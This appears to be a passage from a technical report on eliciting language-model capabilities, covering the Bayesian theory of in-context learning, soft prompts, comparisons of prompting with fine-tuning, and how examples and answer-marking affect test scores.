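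Experiments tested the theory on small networks trained on artificial text with hidden concepts. Accuracy depended on the order of the examples in the prompt, and in some settings the networks did better with no examples at all, as GPT-3 did on some tasks. The theory doesn't explain why larger networks used examples better even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones.

The proof assumes that the pretraining data includes the prompt's concept. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), later researchers relaxed several of Xie and colleagues' other conditions, but one of the main results still requires the pretraining data to be a mixture of the tasks the model will face.

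### Two things a prompt cannot do

If the target is a single task covered in pretraining, some sequence of ordinary tokens will bring the ideal predictor arbitrarily close to that target. Genewein and colleagues identify two general cases in which this can fail.

**Targets that mix several tasks.** Suppose each new sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. The right predictor starts at 0.5 and quickly identifies the coin. After ten heads in a row, it assigns almost all probability to the 0.8 coin, so it predicts 0.80. The predictor trained on coins of every bias predicts 11/12, or 0.92, because it still gives weight to coins with biases of 0.9 and above.

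No prompt made of coin flips fixes this. Twenty flips from the 0.8 coin would improve predictions for that coin and worsen them for the other. Five heads and five tails correctly keep the first prediction at 0.5, but the predictor then updates too slowly, giving 0.54 after one more head when the correct value is 0.68. The target requires a posterior with two peaks, but updating a uniform prior on coin flips can produce only one. The peak also narrows as the prompt gets longer, since the posterior variance after $n$ flips is at most $1/(4n)$.

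**Substantially novel tasks.** A prompt can't shift weight onto a task that had none, and it will fail if the task calls for behaviour unlike that of anything in the training mixture. A coin bias that never came up in training is not novel in this sense, because the network learned to handle biases in general. A coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails is novel. The ideal predictor for ordinary coins depends only on the counts, so after 100 alternating flips it still gives heads a probability of 0.5. It loses 0.69 nats on every flip, even though the pattern is simple, and a longer prompt won't help. If training had included alternating sequences, a few flips would have been enough for the network to pick up the pattern.

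Both limits have exceptions. If training used only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt leaves the posterior split between them. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that reads its prompt as a program and adopts whatever mixture the program computes. They call it artificial, but a large language model is arguably a little like it. A user can write "this coin is either the 0.2 coin or the 0.8 coin", and a model that follows instructions well might respond in a way that no list of flips could produce.

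Mixed targets matter for testing because question sets often contain several kinds of question. Putting five worked questions on protein structure into every prompt may improve the model's answers to similar questions but worsen its answers on laboratory safety. Unlike the coin predictor, though, the tester knows which kind of question comes next and can choose matching examples.

### Soft prompts and weight tuning

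Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on two small networks, an LSTM and a one-layer Transformer (the design behind current language models). They trained both on flips of coins with uniformly random biases, then adapted them to a new target either by adding a six-item prefix to the sequence or by changing the weights.

The simplest prefix is made of ordinary flips. Six flips allow only 64 possibilities, so the researchers tried them all. A soft prompt replaces the flips with vectors of real numbers, which gradient descent tunes while the network's weights stay fixed. These vectors need not correspond to any word or symbol, so they can produce internal states in the network that no typed text would.

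When the target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2, the soft prompt brought both networks to optimal performance. The effect largely lasted for 200 flips, although the tuning had used sequences of only 50. None of the 64 ordinary prefixes reached that level, because six flips are too little evidence to establish the bias. Under the formula above, six flips with one head give 0.25, and six with none give 0.125. Most of the methods that changed the weights also did very well.

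When the target was the pair of coins, no prefix reached optimal performance, even when the soft prompt was lengthened to 25 vectors, although the soft prompt did improve on the unprompted network. Tuning all the weights reached optimal performance on both networks. LoRA, a method that takes less compute and trains a small addition to the weights, also did so on the Transformer. So the theoretical limit held even for soft prompts, which it does not strictly cover, and changing the weights overcame it.

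Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for networks that had received no training, and the results complicate the use of soft prompts as evidence about what a model can do. The untrained LSTM barely improved, but the untrained Transformer came close to optimal performance on both the pair of coins and coins of random bias, although it deteriorated quickly beyond 50 flips. An untrained network has no skill at predicting coins, so the tuning must have supplied much of it. Each prompt had been fitted to 256,000 sequences, which is closer to fine-tuning than to writing a few examples. Such a prompt may well not be "reasonable" under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, and a high score with it would not prove that the model already had the capability.

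In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that there is a Transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class when given the right prompt. However, they also constructed datasets that a given single Transformer layer cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. What a soft prompt can achieve therefore depends heavily on the network. Genewein and colleagues cite a study of larger models by Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), which found that prompting methods can "elicit skills present in the pretrained model" but may not teach tasks that require new patterns of attention.

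Soft prompts are also unavailable to many users. Tuning one normally requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send text to a commercial model is limited to ordinary words.

### Do large models behave this way?

The experiments used tiny networks and a task with a known answer. With a large language model, nobody knows every task in the pretraining data or how common each one was, so the ideal prediction can't be calculated for most prompts. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that "substantially novel" is hard to define at this scale. A model that can follow a written procedure might complete a task that appears nowhere in its training data by combining steps that do appear there. If such a task counts as covered by pretraining, the second limit excludes very little, and if it doesn't, the limit is false for models that can do this.

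In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested how open language models predict coin flips. Most of the models had up to about 8 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. As more flips were added to the prompt, the models' predictions moved towards the coin's true bias. As few as three flips made a noticeable difference, but even after 100 the predictions did not fully match the bias.

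Gupta and colleagues changed the coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through a run of 100 flips to see how the models updated. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts every flip equally, fitted the predictions poorly. A version that gradually discounts older flips fitted much better, and in some cases almost perfectly. If the discount were 10% per flip, the predictor would never have more than about ten flips' worth of evidence, however long the prompt, so extra examples would soon stop helping.

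Discounting earlier examples can be consistent with the Bayesian account, because an ideal predictor should trust recent evidence more if sources often change partway through the training data. The effects of example order that Lu and colleagues found can be consistent with it too, since order carries meaning in ordinary text and a good predictor has no general reason to ignore it. But these results rule out the simple version of the theory, in which the model treats examples as interchangeable draws from one fixed task.

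Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested that version directly. For interchangeable data, a Bayesian predictor's forecast should not change, on average, when the predictor adds data that it has made up itself. The coin formula passes this test. After ten flips with two heads it predicts 0.25. An imagined head, with probability 0.25, would move this to 4/13, and an imagined tail, with probability 0.75, would move it to 3/13. The average is

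$$0.25\times\tfrac{4}{13} + 0.75\times\tfrac{3}{13} = 0.25.$$

Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian. They gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Most models roughly passed over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more frequent over 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about symptoms and disease. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

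That is right if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian. But the clearest failures with coins came in long runs of the model's own output, where small errors can build up. Few-shot prompts usually contain real examples and ask for one answer, so the approximation may be much better there. The failures on numbers and medical text are harder to attribute to accumulated error, since those runs were fairly short.

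In a more recent test, *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared their predictions with the same $(k+1)/(n+2)$ formula. Larger models distinguished the coins more clearly, but their predictions were often closer to 0 or 1 than the formula's, while those of small models were often closer to 0.5. Gupta and colleagues had found no benefit from size in an older family of models, so the effect of scale probably depends on the models. The formula also assumes that all coin biases were equally common in training. Nobody knows whether this is true of these models, so a departure from the formula is not necessarily an error in updating.

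Samanta and colleagues' other tests give a stronger reason for caution. In one, they gave a model a person's film ratings and had it infer which of four types of viewer the person was, then predict the person's rating for another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. In the Bayesian formula, a better posterior leads directly to a better prediction. These results suggest that a model might recognise the task from a prompt and still fail to use that information well.

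All seven of those models had been through post-training, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory describes a network trained to predict a mixture of sequences, whereas post-training optimizes for human preferences or rewards. Falck and colleagues suggest that this may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed further from Bayesian behaviour than GPT-3 in the coin tests. Post-training may also make models more responsive to descriptions. When Gupta and colleagues stated a coin's bias in words, the base models gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated bias. Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, especially when the stated bias was 0% or 100%.

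*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly argued for the Bayesian account in toy domains, and proposes a version for practical, large-scale settings. For now, the account seems most useful for predicting which way examples will move a model, and much less reliable for calculating where the model will end up.

### Reading a failed few-shot test

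Suppose a tester puts five solved examples of a dangerous task into a prompt and the model fails. The failure would mean that pretraining had not covered the task if the model were an ideal predictor, the task were a single task, and the examples were enough to identify it, but each of these assumptions can be wrong.

Five examples may be too few for a rare task, and a bound from Ortega and colleagues shows why. The mixture includes every task with its prior weight, so it gives a sequence at least $P(\tau)$ times the probability that the right task would give it. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total excess loss over the sequence is at most $\ln(1/P(\tau))$, which is 13.8 nats for a task with a prior weight of one in a million. If each example supplies one nat of evidence for the right task over its rivals, the odds after five examples are still roughly 6,700 to 1 against it.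 The model will then behave as if it faced a different task, and a five-shot test will miss a capability the model has. Fourteen examples would make the right task the more likely one.

A clear instruction can sometimes replace those examples, as it did in Reynolds and McDonell's translation test. The failure also does not show which part of the task was missing. A model may recognise a virology question but lack the facts to answer it, in which case more examples of the format would not help. Such gaps occur because a network of limited size cannot store everything in its training data.

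The test is more informative when the tester adds examples in steps. If the score is still rising at the last step, the tester has not found its maximum. If the score levels off well below success, under several formats and with clear instructions, this is some evidence that more examples of the same kind won't elicit the capability. Some doubt remains, because the score would also level off if the model gave less weight to older examples.

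Even a convincing plateau is weak evidence about what someone who can change the weights could achieve. In the coin experiments, weight tuning reached a target that the tested prefixes could not, and the theory gives no reason to expect training to fail on a task just because prompting does. A failed few-shot test can therefore support a claim only about users who are limited to sending text.

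## In-context learning compared with learning by gradient descent

Gradient descent is the usual way to change a model's weights. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on some examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A tester with five solved examples can put them in the prompt or run gradient descent on them. In controlled comparisons, the better method depends on what the model has to learn. The evidence from large language models is mostly against some researchers' argument that the two methods are much the same because a Transformer performs gradient descent internally as it reads the examples. If that argument were right, a tester could use whichever method took fewer resources.

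### Training the starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, a method that trains a network to be easy to fine-tune. It has two nested loops. The inner loop takes a task $\mathcal{T}_i$, measures the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of the network $f_\theta$ on a few examples, and takes one or more gradient steps of size $\alpha$ from the starting weights $\theta$:

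$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_\theta).$$

The outer loop tests the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ on new examples from the same task. It then changes the *starting* weights so that the adapted ones would have done better, summing over a batch of tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_{\mathcal{T}_i} \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(f_{\theta_i'}).$$

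Suppose the tasks are straight lines through zero with slopes of 1 and 3, the network has a single weight, which is its estimate of the slope, and one inner step halves the distance to the right slope. From a starting weight of 0, the network reaches 0.5 on the first line and 1.5 on the second, so it is off by 0.5 and 1.5. From a starting weight of 2, it reaches 1.5 and 2.5, so it is off by only 0.5 on each. The outer loop moves the starting weight towards 2.

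MAML and the memory-based method both train on many tasks, but they adapt to a new one differently.

| | Memory-based | Gradient-based (MAML) |
|---|---|---|
| What training produces in advance | A procedure for adapting, encoded in fixed weights | Starting weights from which a few gradient steps go a long way |
| Where the adaptation is | In the internal state that the network computes from the examples | In the changed weights |
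| What it costs | The network must process the examples or keep the resulting state, and a context limit may cap their number | Each task needs gradient computations and its own set of changed weights, but later questions need no examples |
| When it is lost | When the context resets | When someone restores the old weights or further training overwrites the change |

Text prediction trains a language model, at least implicitly, to learn in context but not to learn by gradient descent, since nothing in ordinary pretraining measures how well the model would do after a fine-tuning step. This may matter in practice, as Finn and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning on varied tasks, MAML's starting weights did substantially better than those from ordinary pretraining.

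### Gradient descent inside a Transformer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argues that in-context learning and learning by gradient descent can be the same computation. In a Transformer, a standard attention layer scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, and the softmax function converts these scores into proportions that add up to one. The researchers used a simpler layer without softmax, called linear attention.

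Take a prompt that contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks for the output for 3. The rule is to double the input, so the true answer is 6. A program could learn the rule by gradient descent on a model $y = wx$, with a starting weight of 0, a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and half the summed squared error as its loss. The first step changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\,x_i = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0,$$

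so the program predicts 3.0 for an input of 3.

A linear attention layer can produce the same number without storing a weight $w$ anywhere. It multiplies the new input $x$ by each example's input to get a matching score, then uses the scores to weight the examples' outputs:

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x) = 0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3.0.$$

The two calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order. In its second step, gradient descent uses the remaining errors on the examples, 1 and 2, to add 0.5 to the weight, which gives a prediction of 4.5. A second attention layer can do the same, because the first layer can also subtract its predictions from the examples' outputs and pass on the remainders. Each further step halves the distance between the prediction and 6.

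A step size of 0.2 would have reached 6 in one step. With a third example, (3, 6), the same step size would overshoot to 16.8. Von Oswald and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the loss over the examples, which divides the step size by the number of examples. They also found that training sets the step size to whatever works best on average across the tasks.

The equations show only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on random linear problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent. The match held even on inputs outside the training range, where both methods did badly. When the researchers averaged the trained weights with their hand-designed ones, after a simple rescaling, the loss stayed the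 same. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for linear data of this kind, a one-layer network that minimises its training loss implements a gradient step.

Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a modified version that also transforms the inputs at each step. Networks with softmax still resembled gradient descent, but less closely than networks without it.

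At about the same time, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different design, in which several layers together carry out one step. In the paper's experiments, small models behaved like gradient descent, but larger ones behaved like ordinary least squares, which solves for the best-fitting line directly and would answer 6 in the example above. This also fits the Bayesian account, since the exact solution is the ideal prediction on simple linear problems, and gradient descent is one way of approaching it.

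Later work has studied attention closer to the kind real models use. *Softmax $\geq$ Linear* (2025) proposes that Transformers "may learn to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent", a version of gradient descent that uses a measure of similarity between examples. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Objections from real language models

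Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that some Transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that this equivalence arises in models trained on ordinary text, for any well-defined task. The experiments on linear problems support the first claim, but the networks in them had trained on long series of example pairs from the same kind of problem as the test, which the text used to train language models only occasionally resembles.

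The hand-designed weights also look unlike those of real models. Shen and colleagues calculate that, at the size of Meta's open model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the design's weight matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This objection is limited, because many different sets of weights can carry out the same computation, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that their design is not unique.

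The effect of example order is a stronger argument against equating the two. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order cannot affect the result, but order strongly affected the few-shot scores in Lu and colleagues' tests. Some versions of gradient descent take the examples one at a time and do depend on order. Shen and colleagues tested two of these on LLaMA-7B, using ten orders of eight news stories, and in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order. This rules out an exact match with the methods they tested, but in-context learning could still resemble gradient descent more loosely, for example by giving later examples more weight.

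Shen and colleagues also compared outputs directly by giving LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and looking at the model's ten most probable next tokens. The prompted and fine-tuned models had fewer of these tokens in common than the same model did when prompted with the examples in two different orders. Prompting was also more accurate in most settings. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on news topics and 49% on film reviews. Fine-tuning on 512 examples raised these scores to 69% and 75%, which the researchers describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

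A separate dispute concerns what happens inside the model. Dai and colleagues reported in 2023 that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal values in much the same direction as fine-tuning on those examples does. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis on the same 1.3-billion-parameter models and, as a control, on networks with random weights, which cannot learn in context.

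One measure compares the changes in the attention layers' outputs, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. Averaged over five datasets, the score was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained networks. On a second measure, which compares changes in where attention goes, the trained networks scored about 0.22 and the untrained ones about 0.15. There may be some real similarity, but it is small. The original version of the first measure was misleading because it can give two random, unrelated changes a score of 0.25.

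Deutch and colleagues identify a structural reason for the low scores. When a model reads a prompt, the change at each layer depends only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, it also depends on later layers, because the error is measured at the output and passed backwards. When the researchers modified gradient descent to update each layer without information from later layers, the first measure rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on average over six datasets and the second from 0.27 to 0.34, but both remained low.

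The claim that reading a prompt amounts to fine-tuning the whole model is poorly supported. Deutch and colleagues do not dispute the narrower claim that a Transformer can fit a small model inside itself as it reads. Small networks trained for the purpose clearly do this on linear problems, but whether large language models do it on ordinary tasks is unresolved. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of LLaMA-7B that might hold such a model, so they tried only a few likely ones. The theory gives testers no grounds for treating a model's score with prompting as an estimate of its score after fine-tuning.

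### The same data by both routes

Early comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning often used models of very different sizes, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters for prompting and a model with 350 million for fine-tuning. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on the same models, which came from Meta's OPT family and ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. It gave each model 16 examples and repeated the test with ten different sets. The main task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A second test used sentences designed to catch models that rely on words the two sentences share.

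When both methods used the same models, prompting lost its earlier advantage on these harder sentences. After training on one of the datasets, fine-tuned models scored higher than prompted ones on the harder test by 12 percentage points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 at 13 billion, and about the same at 30 billion. Results for both methods varied a lot between runs. The OPT models are now old, and their context was too short to fit 32 examples from one dataset. Shen and colleagues usually found prompting better, but the two studies scored answers differently. Mosbach and colleagues compared only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", while Shen and colleagues required the right label to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary.

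In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems by using invented languages, which no model can have seen in training. Each language is a set of grammar rules that generates strings of symbols, so the prompt needs no instructions. The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They either put between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language in the prompt or trained the model on them for up to 50 passes. A model passed if it gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with errors.

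On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better than prompting for most models, though prompting came close for some. On related languages with different rules, the two methods did equally well, and both did well only when the new language was similar to the first. Results from prompting also varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used, while all the models learned well with fine-tuning. A failed few-shot test on one model is therefore weak evidence about another model, even one of similar size.

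When the task is to use facts, however, in-context learning can work better than finetuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information in context and through finetuning. One dataset contained descriptions of fictional celebrities. For half of them, the training sentences always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...", and the test gave the description and asked the model to pick the right name from four options.

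With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. During fine-tuning, the model had seen other celebrities' names at the end of sentences, and it chose those names regardless of the description. The model could use what it had learned in only one direction, but from its score it would seem to have learned nothing about these people.

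Prompting had a smaller advantage on the other datasets. One consisted of invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Prompting did better on reversed statements and on conclusions that combined two facts. Fine-tuning could partly handle reversals on this dataset, probably because related facts pointed to the same answer. Both methods struggled when the training documents stated only one fact about a category.

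Lampinen and colleagues then prompted a model to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training documents, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity questions and better in many of the other tests. The additions only made explicit what the original documents already implied. The study covers one model, and the researchers left newer reasoning models to future work.

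These findings are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues. Gradient descent suits learning a grammar because every training string repeats the same regularity. The celebrity questions require the model to use a fact in a different form from the one it saw, which is easier when the sentence stating the fact is in its context.

### Making a gradient step act like a prompt

The weakness on facts might be a limit of weight updates in general, or it might arise because the starting weights weren't trained to learn well from such updates. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025) tests this by applying MAML to the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model. The inner loop takes one gradient step on a passage. The outer loop changes the starting weights so that, after this step, the model answers questions about the passage as it would with the passage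 in its prompt. In a second version, the outer loop trains the model to give the correct answers instead.

The table gives accuracy for the version with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues report very similar results for the other version. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages, and on WikiText the model continues an encyclopedia text. LoRA is the form of weight tuning from the coin experiments that uses less compute.

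| Condition | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 87.7% | 43.0% |
| One gradient step, original starting weights | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| One gradient step, after MAML on all weights | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| One gradient step, after MAML with LoRA in both loops | 72.0% | 38.3% |

On SQuAD, MAML on all the weights closed 28% of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting, and MAML with LoRA closed about 61%, so the starting weights account for a good part of the difference. However, a model trained with MAML on WikiText and then fine-tuned on SQuAD scored 47.8%, practically the same as without MAML. The training also prepared the model to learn from one passage at a time. After updates on 16 passages, its accuracy on SQuAD fell to 39.6%, below the original model's 42.6% under the same conditions.

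MAML's inner step is similar to test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the examples in a prompt before the model answers. With five solved examples, a tester can hold out each one in turn and train the model to answer it from the other four. The model then answers the real question, often with all five examples still in its prompt, and the tester restores the original weights before the next prompt. In the doubling problem above, the weight would move from 0 to 1.0, the model would answer 3.0, and the weight would return to 0.

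Test-time training lets a tester use both in-context learning and gradient descent on the same examples. It takes more compute than prompting because each new set of examples needs its own gradient steps. Like a soft prompt, it is unavailable to someone who can only send text.

### What one null result leaves open

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on the manuals for an industrial control system, and the model then fails questions that require combining facts from two manuals. The celebrity experiment shows why this failure would be weak evidence that the manuals do not help. An attacker who has the manuals can paste them into the prompt, and the model may then answer correctly. The tester should therefore also test the model with the manuals in the prompt, and could add conclusions drawn from the manuals to the fine-tuning data.

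The opposite error is just as possible. Five examples of an obscure command language in the prompt may not be enough for the model to write working commands, while fine-tuning on a thousand examples might well succeed. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, fine-tuning was best at learning from many repeated patterns.

A null result from fine-tuning also depends on how well the tester trained the model. Ghosh and colleagues note that some earlier studies that found prompting better had fine-tuned for as little as one pass through the data. The low scores that Shen and colleagues got from eight examples came from too much training, since the model made 200 passes through the examples and probably memorised them. Before concluding that a capability is absent, a tester should vary the number of examples and the length of training, and check that the same procedure can teach the model a harmless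 task of similar difficulty.

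## How much examples change test scores

Solved examples usually raised the scores of base models such as GPT-3. Later models have learned to follow instructions and write out their reasoning, so solved examples often add little, and on maths problems they often lower the score. Comparing zero-shot and few-shot results matters most for tests of hazardous knowledge, but hardly any such comparisons have been published.

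### Examples as a cue to reason

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 solved examples with only short answers on factual tests such as WebQuestions. For problems that take several steps, researchers later added the intermediate steps to the examples so that the model would write out its own steps before answering.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues obtained much of this benefit without examples by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Models that would otherwise have answered immediately wrote out a chain of thought first and did much better. This suggests that examples had helped partly by prompting models to reason before answering. Many current models do so without a cue, so examples help them less.

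### Three small models on school maths

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much examples still help on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, specialised for mathematical reasoning, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. Each few-shot prompt contained 1 to 16 problems with written solutions, drawn at random from GSM8K's training questions. Scores were averaged over ten runs.

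Mathstral scored 83.8% when given only the problem and at most 74.2% when also given examples from the dataset. Llama-3.1 rose from 67.3% to as much as 80.3% with examples, but it reached 81.4% without any when the researchers added "Let's think step by step". Qwen2.5 scored 88.6% on the problem alone and at most 87.6% with examples, a drop of about 1 point. The paper's text gives its best score with examples as 83.4%, which would be a drop of about 5 points, but the detailed results include the higher score.

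Each few-shot figure is the best of 20 combinations of prompt wording, marking method and number of examples, so the comparison slightly favours few-shot prompting. Even so, Mathstral's score was almost 10 points lower with examples than without.

Pushkin and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Examples guide a model towards step-by-step working, but they also distract it, because it has to imitate someone else's style, follow a particular answer format and take account of unrelated problems while it solves its own. As models get better at reasoning unprompted, they benefit less from the guidance but are still distracted by the examples.

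One of their problems asks how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after some has spilled. Mathstral worked through the quantities and got the right answer, 15 litres. Llama-3.1 first answered 16, then calculated 15, and then produced an argument for returning to 16. The researchers chose this problem to show the contrast, and Llama-3.1 sometimes reasons well without help. But a model that tends to answer before reasoning has more to gain from examples that put the reasoning first.

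The style of the examples seems to matter more than their presence. When given its own solutions as examples, Mathstral scored between 81.6% and 83.6%, close to its zero-shot result. This is good evidence for the distraction account, although the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the examples may also have come from easier problems.

Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 both scored highest with examples in the prompt, so the results do not show that testers should give up on examples. Llama-3.1's best score, 84.4%, came with 16 solutions that the model had written when asked to think step by step. Qwen2.5's best, 91.6%, also came with examples of this kind. Only Mathstral did best without examples, scoring 86.1% when asked to think step by step. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between the score on the bare problem and the score with the best prompt tried, was 17.1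 points for Llama-3.1, 3.0 for Qwen2.5 and 2.3 for Mathstral.

The paper dates from August 2026, but all three models are from 2024 and are far smaller than the systems developers now test for dangerous capabilities. The paper also covers only one maths test and uses random examples, so carefully chosen ones might have worked better.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) address two of these limits in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and the harder MATH problem set, and compared several methods of choosing examples. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step. For most of the stronger models, eight examples did no better than none, however they were chosen. When the researchers varied the number of examples, any improvement over using none was around 0.2 points. Weaker or older models, such as Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters,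 gained significantly from examples.

Cheng and colleagues also tried better examples, with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 or a larger Qwen model. These generally beat the standard examples but only occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt. When the researchers replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", most scores hardly changed, and they concluded that strong models tend to ignore the examples. That would explain why examples don't help, but not why Mathstral lost 10 points. Mathstral, which they did not test, may follow examples more closely than the models they used.

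### Marking errors that look like learning

A marking program has to find the answer in the model's text before comparing it with the key. Pushkin and colleagues tried two ways of finding it on the same solutions. The first was a rule that looked for a number after four hash signs, which is how GSM8K's own solutions end. The other was a follow-up prompt that asked the model for only its final answer, as a single number. The table shows Qwen2.5's results without any instruction about the answer format.

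| Examples in the prompt | Score by the rule | Answers the rule could not read | Score by the follow-up prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

Qwen2.5's rule-based scores rose because the examples taught it to write the hash signs, not because they improved its maths. The follow-up scores show that its maths stayed about the same and was slightly worse with 16 examples.

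The one-example score was low because the rule could not read most of the answers. It could read only 3.5% of them, and 3.0% of all answers were correct, so about 86% of the readable ones were right, almost the same as the follow-up score. Telling the model in the prompt how to format its answer also solved most of the problem, raising the one-example score under the rule to 83.3%.

The same kind of error can count against zero-shot prompts instead. Cheng and colleagues found that common evaluation programs for GSM8K take the last number in the output as the answer. In their zero-shot tests, the models often put the answer in a mathematical box notation, which the programs misread. Examples therefore appeared to improve the models' reasoning, but they mainly made the answer easier for the programs to find. Once the misreading was corrected, the zero-shot prompt did better than the few-shot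 ones.

Answer formatting can lower scores on multiple-choice tests too. In *CyberMaskQA* (2026), a computer security test, three models averaged between 75.2% and 78.0%, while Ministral-3-8B scored 40.8%. The researchers attributed the low score partly to failures in extracting the model's answers, since it often wrote a long justification before giving its letter. On a dangerous-capability test, evaluators could mistake a score like that for a lack of knowledge.

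### Reasoning models and other newer systems

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 says that few-shot prompts consistently lower the model's performance, and it recommends zero-shot prompts. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori et al., 2024) reported that examples also tended to hinder OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on medical questions.

Later comparisons mostly agree, at least on reasoning tasks. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning in versions of the real world with altered rules. A later release of R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Its score could not have risen, so this result could show harm from the examples but not a benefit. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, also scored lower with examples under one set of rules, falling from 89% to 67%.

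In a cleaner comparison, *TEMPER* (2026) had twelve open models write out their reasoning on GSM8K both with and without examples. The models averaged 80.9% with no examples and 74.9% with eight. The researchers think simple examples probably constrained how the models reasoned, which fits the distraction account.

Examples can also lower scores when they leave out the reasoning. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a multilingual test for Southeast Asia, three examples made models notably worse at maths and science but helped most of them with question answering and summaries. The maths and science examples contained only final answers. *DeepSEA* suggests that the models may have copied this format and skipped the working they would otherwise have done. A tester who sees a drop like this should try examples with full solutions before concluding that examples hurt the model.

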